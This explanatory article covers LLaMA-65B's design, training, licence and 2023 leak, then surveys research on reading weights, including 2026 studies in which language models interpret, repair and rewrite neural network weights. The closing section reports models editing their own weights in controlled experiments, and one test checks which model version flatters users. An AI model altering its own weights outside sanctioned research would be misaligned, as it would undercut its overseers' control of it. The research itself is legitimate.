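# LLaMA-65B and what open weights let outside researchers study

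## What LLaMA-65B is and how its weights became public

LLaMA-65B is a language model that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. It has about 65 billion weights, the stored numbers that determine what a model computes. It is the largest of four models with the same design; the others have roughly 7, 13 and 33 billion weights. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted all four models on a file-sharing network, and since then anyone with enough disk space has been able to download a copy.

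A researcher who has a model's weights can read the stored numbers, record the intermediate results while the model processes a sentence, change either of them, train the model further, or repeat a test years later on exactly the same system. Someone who uses a model only through its developer's service sends text and gets text back, and the developer can replace the model at any time. It is harder to say how much researchers have learned from the extra access, partly because many of them worked on later Llama models or on smaller ones, which are cheaper to run. A result on the 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for the 65-billion-parameter one.

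### From text to logits

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and LLaMA has a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 of them. To write, the program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the announcement, says the vocabulary was built with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and keeps merging the pairs that occur together most often. Every digit is its own token, so the number 2023 takes four. The tokenizer represents any character outside the vocabulary by its raw bytes, so it can handle any text.

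Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The model first replaces each token with a list of 8,192 numbers, which it looks up in a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The lists then pass through 80 layers in sequence. Each layer has its own weights and two parts, attention and feed-forward. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the list at "is" can include information from "France" and "capital". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the list it started from, and the list stays 8,192 numbers long throughout. This length is called the hidden dimension.

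The numbers in these lists, and the others that a layer computes along the way, are activations. Weights are fixed when training ends and are the same for every prompt, but activations vary with the text and exist only while the model processes it. This difference matters for nearly everything that outsiders have done with the model.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final position's list by a second table, again 32,000 by 8,192, and gets 32,000 raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

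p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as likely. In the example, "Paris" should be far more likely than any other token.

The model's computation ends with those scores. The surrounding program then chooses a token, and may always take the most likely one or draw one at random. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. LLaMA's first users soon found that two people with identical weights could therefore get very different text.

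### Where the 65 billion weights sit

The total is easy to check by hand, and the sum shows what a researcher who opens the files will find there.

Each attention layer in LLaMA-65B has 64 heads that run in parallel, each working with lists of 8,192 / 64 = 128 numbers. A head turns the current position's list into a query, and turns the lists at that position and all earlier ones into keys and values. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the head brings to the current position. The layer uses four matrices, each 8,192 by 8,192. Three produce the queries, keys and values for all the heads at once, and the fourth combines the heads' results.

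The feed-forward part has three matrices. Two each expand the list from 8,192 numbers to 22,016. The model passes one expanded list through a smooth curve, multiplies the two lists together entry by entry, and uses the third matrix to bring the product back to 8,192 numbers. Transformers, LLaMA's family of designs, traditionally used two feed-forward matrices and an inner width of four times the hidden dimension d, which makes 2 × d × 4d = 8d² weights. With three matrices, Touvron and colleagues cut the width to two thirds of 4d, which keeps the total at 8d². For d = 8,192 that gives 21,845.3, which Meta's code rounds up to 22,016, the next multiple of 256.

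| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 8,192² | 268,435,456 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 8,192 × 22,016 | 541,065,216 |
| One whole layer | sum of the two | 809,500,672 |
| All layers | 80 × 809,500,672 | 64,760,053,760 |
| Two token tables | 2 × 32,000 × 8,192 | 524,288,000 |
| Total | | 65,284,341,760 |

The sum leaves out about 1.3 million weights that rescale the lists before each part of a layer, or about 0.002% of the model. A public copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, is listed at 65.3 billion weights, which matches the sum. About two thirds of the weights are in the feed-forward matrices, and less than one percent are in the token tables.

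LLaMA-65B takes up about 131 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, the usual format for distributing a model. Meta trained it on Nvidia A100 chips, which have up to 80 gigabytes of memory each, so running the model in that format requires at least two of them. This is much of the reason most academic groups studied smaller versions of LLaMA.

### Training

LLaMA-65B was trained on a single task, predicting the next token in a text, and each training step adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the prediction error. It is a base model, which means it had no later training to hold a conversation or refuse requests. If asked a question, it may well continue with more questions, since that is a plausible continuation of the text.

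Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, or roughly 350,000 updates of the weights. They used 2,048 A100 chips, each processing about 380 tokens a second. At the combined rate of about 778,000 tokens a second, training would take a little under 21 days, which is consistent with the 21 days and 1,022,362 chip-hours they reported.

The text came from sources that anyone could in principle obtain:

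| Source | Share of training text | Passes over the source | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages | 67.0% | 1.10 | 3.3 TB |
| C4, a filtered set drawn from the same archive | 15.0% | 1.06 | 783 GB |
| Program code from GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 GB |
| Wikipedia in 20 languages | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 GB |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 GB |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 GB |
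| Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites | 2.0% | 1.03 | 78 GB |

As the third column shows, the model trained on most web pages about once, but on Wikipedia and the books, which included a collection called Books3, more than twice on average. Repetition makes a model more likely to store a passage word for word.

The project's main bet was to train small models on more text than existing advice recommended. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a model's size and its data. For a model with 10 billion weights, they recommended 200 billion tokens, or 20 per weight. Touvron and colleagues objected that this considers only the compute used for training. Running a model also takes compute every time, and a small model trained for longer needs less of it than a large one of the same quality. They found that their model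 with 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens, or about 150 per weight. The argument applies much less to the 65-billion model, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 21 per weight, almost exactly the recommended ratio, so its training departed least from existing advice among the four LLaMA models.

A lot of the development work was also never made public. Touvron and colleagues estimate that development used 2,048 chips for about five months and 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four final training runs account for 777. The rest presumably went largely to trial runs, such as the experiments which suggested that mixing differently filtered versions of the web improves results. The paper mentions that finding in a sentence and gives no data for it.

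### What Meta gave out and what it kept

Approved applicants received the weights of all four models. Meta also published the inference code, the program that loads the weights and generates text, and a model card, a short document on a model's origin and intended use. According to Hugging Face's copy of the card, *LLaMA Model Card*, Meta's FAIR research group trained the models between December 2022 and February 2023. The paper also gives the data recipe in the table above, the filtering steps, and the training settings.

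Meta did not release the assembled data set, the training code or the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Outsiders can collect the same kinds of text and apply similar filters, as the company Together AI set out to do in April 2023, but the result will differ in detail from the data LLaMA was trained on. That makes it difficult to prove that a particular document was or was not in the training set. Without the checkpoints, researchers can study the final model but learn almost nothing about when it acquired any given ability.

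These gaps are the reason for distinguishing open-weight models from fully open ones, which newspapers often fail to do. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, defines open-weight models as those whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Fully open models also come with their training data and code. Outsiders can use closed models only through a service run by the developer or a host. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because they come with much of their data but not all of it.

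When Meta announced LLaMA, it was not quite an open-weight model, because people had to apply for access. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta wrote that it was "publicly releasing" the model, but also that it would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Meta said it restricted access to prevent misuse.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed the holder to use, copy and adapt the models only for non-commercial research. The permission was personal, and Meta could withdraw it by giving notice. Any breach ended it automatically. The agreement ruled out commercial and production use, military use, surveillance (including research on surveillance) and biometric processing, and it applied the same limits to any data the models produced. A company that trained its own product on LLaMA's output would therefore have broken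 the terms even if it never shared the weights.

LLaMA's release does not fit the usual meaning of open source. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998, requires, in Lambert's summary, free redistribution, available source, permission for derived works and no discrimination against people or fields of use. LLaMA's licence fails the last condition because it excludes commerce and the armed forces. It also fails on redistribution, because it allowed people to pass on copies only for non-commercial research. Even with a permissive licence, the training code and data would still have been missing. The press used the term anyway. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, for example, described the original offer as an open-source package that people could request.

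### The leak and the takedown requests

The application process controlled access for about a week. Computing reported that a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a torrent of the models on 3 March 2023. A torrent is a small file that lets people download a large one in pieces from each other's computers, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the download contained the entire package.

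Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who publishes as shawwn (2023), described the following days in an interview with The Verge. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but Presser found a working download link among the files that had already arrived. Meta had sent this link to the approved applicant who then leaked the models. Presser used it to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, the four models total about 235 gigabytes, which would take about 18 minutes to download at that speed. This is consistent with Presser's recollection of starting to experiment within half an hour.

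Presser told others about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then copied the files to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, which took 90 minutes, and rewrote a download script called llama-dl to fetch them from there. Presser assumes thousands of people used it, based on the announcement's 140,000 views. Presser also thought the leaker was an outside applicant rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by comparing the link in the torrent with its own records.

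At first, people posted rambling, repetitive output from the model and concluded that Meta had exaggerated its quality. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's inference code, which set the temperature too high and did nothing to discourage the program from repeating tokens. Presser judged that the same weights with other settings produced text close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. This judgment was made by eye, on prompts about *Star Trek* among other things, so it is weak evidence of the model's quality. It is better evidence that published results for an open model must include the sampling settings if others are to repeat them.

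Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported the same week that the company also said it would not give up its open research practices.

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to take down repositories that contained the weights, and the site complied. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, shared the wording of a notice that called the copy an unauthorized distribution and a copyright infringement and warned users not to upload the weights. In a letter of 20 March, an agent for Meta (2023) demanded that the code-hosting site GitHub end access to llama-dl and claimed that most of the copies other users had made of it infringed to the same extent.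 Because there were more than a hundred such copies, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

The step had little effect on who could obtain the models, because llama-dl was a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere and GitHub couldn't remove the torrent. The legal claim was also open to question. A draft reply to Meta, posted on GitHub, argued that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data. Lambert said in October 2026 that the terms attached to open models remain largely untested in court.

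Despite the earlier removals, a copy of LLaMA-65B remained available on Hugging Face. According to its page, the copy is meant only for people whom Meta has already approved and who have lost their files or had trouble converting them. Lambert links to this copy as the LLaMA entry in a timeline of open-weight models. LLaMA-65B had become an open-weight model in practice, but its licence was still much more restrictive, so careful researchers had to decide whether to be guided by the model's availability or by its licence.

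### Why an earlier open model had not had the same effect

Outsiders already had large models to study before LLaMA. GPT-NeoX, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, had 20 billion weights. In May 2022 Meta shared OPT, with up to 175 billion weights, and a logbook of its training run. BLOOM, from the large international collaboration BigScience, followed in July 2022 at a similar size. Lambert counts BLOOM as fully open, with data and code, and LLaMA was less open. Presser told The Verge that the largest public model before LLaMA had 20 billion weights, but BLOOM was much larger.

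LLaMA performed well for its size. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no earlier open model could compete with two closed models, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. They reported that LLaMA-65B could. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where blind guessing earns 25%, they listed GPT-NeoX at 33.6% and LLaMA-65B at 63.4%. The developers made these comparisons themselves and took the rivals' scores from the rivals' papers. The gap to GPT-NeoX is too large for differences in method to explain, but the narrower leads over closed models deserve more caution. LLaMA-65B was not the best model of its day, since the developers also listed an OpenAI model well ahead of it on the same test.

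By the paper's estimates, BLOOM took 1.08 million chip-hours to train, OPT-175B took 0.81 million and LLaMA-65B took 1.02 million. LLaMA-65B used about as much computation as BLOOM but was not much more than a third of the size, so Meta could train it on far more text. For a research group, the size mattered at least as much as the scores. A model of 175 billion weights fills 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and needs five of the largest A100 chips, while LLaMA-65B needs two. LLaMA-13B, which beat GPT-3 on most of the tests in the paper, ran on a single chip of an older generation.

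The leak changed what people outside the large companies could investigate, because LLaMA-65B was close in capability to the models those companies kept private. Findings about the inner workings of a weak model may not hold for stronger ones, and a weak model may pass a safety test only because it cannot do the harmful thing.

### The end of the Llama line

Meta soon changed its terms, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. Llama 3 and its successors followed in 2024. The large models of these generations kept much of the original's basic shape. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has the same 80 layers, hidden dimension of 8,192 and 64 attention heads as LLaMA-65B. Among other differences, its vocabulary is four times as large and it was trained on about ten times as much text. It is therefore closer to LLaMA-65B in shape than the 7-billion-parameter model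 is, but further from it in what it learned.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the last of the Llama family. On 8 April 2026, Meta announced its replacement, Muse Spark, from a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented it as the model behind the Meta AI assistant, first in the assistant's app and website and then in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Meta's glasses. Muse Spark was closed, though Meta hoped to open later versions. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed model a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. On 6 July, Meta shut down the Llama API, its own service for sending text to Llama models, while it was still in public preview, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026). People could still use the weights they had already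 downloaded.

The short closed period ended in August 2026, when Meta released a model called Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with none of the old restrictions on who may use a model or for what, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. In the American market, the leading developers keep their best models "locked behind closed doors", according to Fortune (2026). On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model that has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them for any one token, and has a licence with some commercial limits. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta held back its more advanced Muse Wonder.

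Muse Spark Open is more than twelve times the size of LLaMA-65B. Meta demonstrated it on two desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, enough for at most about ten bits per weight, so even the demonstration required a compressed copy. Meta also gave the open version additional safety training because it considered that open weights carry their own risks. Researchers who download it therefore get a model closely related to the Muse Spark that Meta serves to the public, but trained differently in the behaviour that safety researchers most want to examine.

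## Reading the weights directly

LLaMA-65B's files identify each weight's layer and matrix, but not what the weight does. Researchers can still learn something from the files before running the model. Sorting and comparing the 65.3 billion weights takes only a disk and an ordinary computer, while running the model in its usual format takes at least two large chips.

### What a random sample catches and misses

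Suppose a researcher draws one million weights at random to find out how widely they vary. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell-shaped curve, an estimate from n of them has a typical relative error of

1 / √(2n),

which for a million weights is about 0.07%. The size of the model does not enter the formula, so a million weights would describe a model of a trillion just as well. Real weights include more extreme values than a bell curve allows, which makes the error larger. The spread also differs from matrix to matrix, so a careful researcher would sample each one separately. A sample is good enough to compare one layer with another.

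Random sampling is nearly useless for finding a particular weight. A sample of a million weights has about a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of including any given one of the 65.3 billion, and a researcher would have to sample half the model for an even chance. This matters because some Llama models depend heavily on a handful of weights, which a random sample of a million would almost certainly miss.

### One weight among seven billion

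Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of LLaMA-7B to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Much of the remaining accuracy came from chance, since most of the tests are multiple-choice. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. When the researchers kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, average accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

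They also measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about real text as a number of equally likely options for the next token. Removing the one weight raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211, while removing the 7,000 raised it to 6.1. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the one weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

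Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight. In LLaMA-7B, it is in the third layer's down-projection, the feed-forward matrix that returns the expanded list to its original length. This weight multiplies entry 7,003 of the expanded list and adds the product to entry 3,968 of the output. Both the input entry and the weight are large, so their product is much larger than anything else in the output. Each later layer adds its result to the list it receives, so the huge value stays in place through most of the model. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight and restored only that value, the model recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

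They found it by running the model on one prompt and looking for a layer where the input and output of the down-projection both spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. They describe the method as data-free because any prompt will do, but it still requires running the model.

Searching the files for the largest numbers does not work as a substitute. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights at Yu and colleagues' coordinates. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a fully open model, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models they picked the weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. They conclude that removing super weights does not harm every language model,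 but their evidence is weak because those five models may have super weights that a search by size misses.

A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. In LLaMA's feed-forward layers, the output of one of the two expanding matrices goes straight into a multiplication. Making all the weights in one row of that matrix ten times larger and those in the matching column of the down-projection ten times smaller would therefore leave the model's results unchanged, apart from rounding. This means a weight's importance depends on the inputs it receives from the rest of the model.

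### Where the huge activations lie

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described the enormous values that super weights produce, in Llama 2 and several other model families. They loosely defined an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. At a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, they found at most four such values among about 40,000 for a short sentence. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2.

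Massive activations appear at fixed entries of the hidden list, whatever the text. These entries match the rows where Yu and colleagues found super weights:

| Model | Layer of the super weights | Output entry they feed | Entries with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 3 | 3,968 | not examined |
| LLaMA-13B | 3 | 2,231 | not examined |
| LLaMA-33B | 4 and 11 | 5,633 | not examined |
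| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2,533 | 1,415 and 2,533 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 4,743 | 2,100 and 4,743 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 2,070 | 2,070 |

In the last three models, the massive activations first appear in the layer that holds the super weight. The directory by Yu and colleagues has no entry for LLaMA-65B. The nearest evidence comes from Llama 2 70B, where Sun and colleagues saw massive activations form in the ninth layer and exceed 15,000. That model is close to LLaMA-65B in size, but Meta trained it separately, and the table shows that even models of neighbouring sizes have outliers in different places.

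Massive activations also follow a pattern in where they appear in the text. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token carries them. In the 7B model, they also appear at the first full stop or line break, and in the 70B model, at some words with little meaning of their own as well, such as "of". When Sun and colleagues set the four values in the 7B model to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their averages instead changed almost nothing, so the researchers concluded that the model uses these activations as constants.

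In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced the effects of outlier weights through Llama 2 7B. They counted a weight as an outlier if it was more than 1,000 times the average size in its row. These weights are mainly in the down-projections of the second layer and the last two layers. In the second layer, outliers in the two expanding matrices produce an extreme value, which the down-projection then amplifies into entries 1,415 and 2,533 of the hidden state. From the next layer on, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry these values. In the last layers, values of opposite sign cancel them out.

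Sun and colleagues regard massive activations as fixed biases, constants that the model adds whatever the input. An and colleagues instead argue that the outlier tokens let an attention head reduce its own contribution by an amount that depends on the text. The shares of attention a head gives to different tokens must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is useful. The outlier tokens have small values in the attention calculation, so attending to them adds very little.

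More recent work traces massive activations partly back to the weights. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one entry in the list entering the critical feed-forward part controls whether massive activations appear. The entry's position is fixed for each model. When an input makes this entry extreme enough, the part's output becomes a mixture of a few columns of the down-projection, which already have the shape of the massive activations.

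### Singular values and the pattern of a random matrix

The work on outliers looks at weights one at a time. Singular values describe how the weights in a matrix act together. Any matrix W can be written as a product of three,

W = U S Vᵀ.

Multiplying a list by Vᵀ rotates it, S stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular directions, and U rotates the result. The stretching factors are the singular values. If the largest is 10, an input along the matching direction comes out ten times as long, while an input along a direction with a singular value near zero comes out close to zero.

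Before training, a model's weights are random numbers, and the singular values of a large random matrix follow a pattern that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967. Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and let its entries be independent with average zero and standard deviation σ. As the matrix grows, its singular values fill the range between

ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m),

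and their density at a value ν inside that range is

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π σ² m ν).

An attention matrix in LLaMA-65B is 8,192 by 8,192. If its entries were independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its singular values would run from about 0 to 181σ. For the down-projection matrix, which is 8,192 by 22,016, the range would be about 58σ to 239σ. Singular values clearly outside these ranges suggest that the matrix gained structure during training.

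Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, made this comparison for three models: Google's BERT, a 410-million-parameter version of EleutherAI's Pythia, and Llama-3.1-8B. The matrices that produce attention queries had many singular values above the upper edge in all three. The matrix that combines the heads' results was much closer to the random pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query, key and value matrices all had large outliers in the layer they examined most closely, and the two expanding matrices of the feed-forward block also departed from the random pattern.

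They interpret the departures as places where the model has learned features of its data. To test this, they ran text through the models, found the directions along which the activations vary most, and measured how closely each singular vector of a weight matrix aligned with the nearest of those directions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the match in one of BERT's expanding matrices exceeded 0.5 for singular values outside the random range and was considerably lower for those inside it. Chance would give a best match of a little over 0.1 among 768 dimensions. Removing singular values from BERT and Pythia also did the most damage when those values came from the regions with departures.

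The smallest singular values also mattered, although a researcher simplifying a matrix would normally discard them first. Removing them from BERT did little harm before the model was fine-tuned for a task, but a lot of harm afterwards. In Pythia, directions with large singular values began to match the activations within the first 1,000 training updates, while many with small ones did so only late in training. Nobody outside Meta could repeat the Pythia comparison on LLaMA-65B, because Meta did not release the model's intermediate checkpoints.

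A matrix that follows the Marchenko-Pastur pattern may still matter to the model. Singular values leave out the directions in U and V, so two matrices with identical singular values can compute entirely different things. The method can also miss a super weight. In theory, one enlarged entry in a random matrix the size of LLaMA-65B's down-projection produces a separate singular value above the range only if it exceeds about 116σ, which is the spread σ multiplied by the fourth root of m × n. An entry of 50σ would not show up in the singular values, but sorting the weights by size would easily reveal it.

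*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) links tokens with unusually large activations to the leading singular direction of a matrix that approximates the layer, and proposes using this direction as a signature to recognise a model. Some evidence suggests that such marks survive later training. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and its chat version have super weights in the same place. Sun and colleagues noticed that Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations at entry 2,070, and suggested that Mixtral may descend from Mistral. Open weights may therefore let outsiders check a developer's account of where a model came from.

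### The argument that the numbers are inscrutable

None of these measurements gives the meaning of a weight in words. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, treat this as a basic fact about language models. Their *A Full Description of an LLM* (2025) describes Llama 3.1 405B step by step. The model stores 16,384 numbers for each entry in its vocabulary, and they print the first 32 for the word "right", beginning with -0.00089, 0.0109 and 0.0010. Soares took two minutes and four seconds to recite those 32 aloud. The full list would take more than 17 hours, after which, he writes, "I would be no wiser than before" about what "right" means to Llama. Reciting every weight in the model would take 5,133 years, and reciting those of LLaMA-65B at the same rate would take about 830.

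They argue that people can know every number in a model and every step of its arithmetic without knowing what it is thinking. They conclude that publishing weights is unlike publishing source code, because no human-readable source exists.

The recitation is a vivid example but a poor test of what can be learned from weights. A row of the vocabulary table means little by itself, but rows for related words tend to point in similar directions. Reading the numbers aloud limits what a person can notice, whereas a computer can compare all 128,256 rows in moments. The stronger version of the claim is that nobody, with any tool, can use the weights to explain what the model does. In November 2026, researchers at MIT tested that claim on much smaller networks.

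### A language model reads and repairs other networks

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave the weights of small neural networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as plain text. They asked it what the networks did, how to repair them and how to write new ones, and they call this weight-space programming. Four of the networks had learned to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a ten-by-ten grid. Astra read 17,253 weights without running any code and named Breakout with 99% confidence. It also named the other three games correctly.

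The repair involved a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 0.8 billion weights. This model often repeats itself until it runs out of room to answer, a fault that its own model card warns about. Astra had a Python session over the weights and could run the model a limited number of times on practice problems. It traced the loops to one direction in the activations, which the feed-forward parts of two layers were adding to. To weaken what a matrix W writes along a direction u of length 1, one can replace it with

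W − α u uᵀ W,

where α is the fraction to remove. Astra subtracted the direction from 64 columns in each of the two layers, 131,072 weights in all or 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%.

The results weaken the strongest form of the inscrutability argument, since Astra correctly described what a network does from its raw numbers. They don't show how far the reading went beyond easy clues. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, points out that they also combine two rather different abilities. Astra named the games without tools, but it repaired Qwen by running code and the model itself. Willison repeated a game reading with a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model on a laptop, so the ability to read weights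 isn't confined to the most advanced closed models.

### What the critics found

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a good human researcher could have done all of it. The game networks' inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input was tied to a square of the grid, so Goedecke needed three lines of Python to map which squares had the largest weights. In Breakout, the player's weights form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The design made the weights easier to read because, by the dimensions in Goedecke's code, 16,000 of them (10 × 10 squares × 5 kinds of input × 32 units), or 93% of the network, connect directly to a labelled place on the board.

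Goedecke makes a similar point about Qwen. Astra wrote four pairs of texts, with and without looping, measured which weights contributed to the difference, and reduced them. People already use this method to remove unwanted behaviour from open models. This is a good objection to the claim that Astra did something people couldn't do. It is less relevant to whether weights are readable, and if anything suggests that people can read them too, given the right tools.

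In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the experiments by strength of evidence and counts the Qwen repair among the solid ones. Takehi and colleagues released complete logs, which an engineer at Hugging Face used to rebuild the edited model and repeat the evaluation. But the edit removed an obstacle, looping, and added no mathematical ability. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Astra reached 48.1% with a budget of 50 runs of the model, but only 14.1% with 25. Each budget was tried only once, so these figures don't show how reliable the method is.

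Maier finds the evidence on reading thinner, with four correct games and three correct shapes in a similar test on image generators. When Astra had to tell from weights alone which of two versions of Gemma flattered its users, it failed in all four attempts. It got all three pairs right once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, but random guessing would do as well one time in eight. Astra's best reading result may be on three small language models with their input and output layers removed, where measurements confirmed that it had listed exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text. Here too, it used a technique that human researchers had published.

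In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu set the grading rules in advance and made several attempts at most of the readings. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. For Atari games, Kundu used networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory, which are not arranged like a board. Claude named three of the four games and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It did much worse on questions about training data. It answered "English" in all 15 runs on three language models, although one had trained on program code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. It seems to have given the most likely answer in general instead of one it had found in the weights.

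Kundu's repair of Qwen bears most directly on whether a successful edit proves understanding. Claude raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4–58.1%, slightly more than Astra did with a different edit. Claude changed the output stage and left the internal looping direction alone. It adjusted the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and scaled the last step before the logits, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting users can change themselves. The scaling alone brought the score to 20.9–22.1%. Since two unrelated edits gave much the same gain, a better score is weak evidence that the editor identified the cause.

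Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, also notes that an editor may find a useful change by search without understanding the network. Ahmed removed the helpful labels and gave the LLM only the layer shapes, the raw numbers and input channels named red, green and blue. According to the summary in *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026), the LLM's readings then rested largely on local arithmetic and memorized expectations. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) adds that the readings broke down when the labels were permuted.

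Training leaves no plan behind for a reader to recover, but a language model that writes a network from scratch knows the design beforehand. Astra's Breakout network scored 517 points, against 25 for one trained for 500 million steps. Maier attributes this to Astra working out a strategy, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and translating it into weights. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, had Claude Fable 5.2 set the 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and found that it used hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that models could write a strategy as code before they could write it as weights.

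### Models that edit themselves

Later in November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested whether a model could repair itself. They gave Qwen3.5 27B its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and up to 20 chances to run itself, and blocked every form of training. They refused edits to the output layer and edits that only rescale a whole matrix, which ruled out the temperature shortcut. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Of the smaller models in the family, the 2B made no edit, the 4B withdrew its edits, and the 9B submitted one that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

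This model, about two fifths the size of LLaMA-65B, is the largest in this line of work, and its gain is much smaller than the 0.8B model's. Again, fewer answers ran out of tokens. Fan and colleagues report that accuracy never fell over eight consecutive sessions, but five of those ended without an edit. Each session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another.

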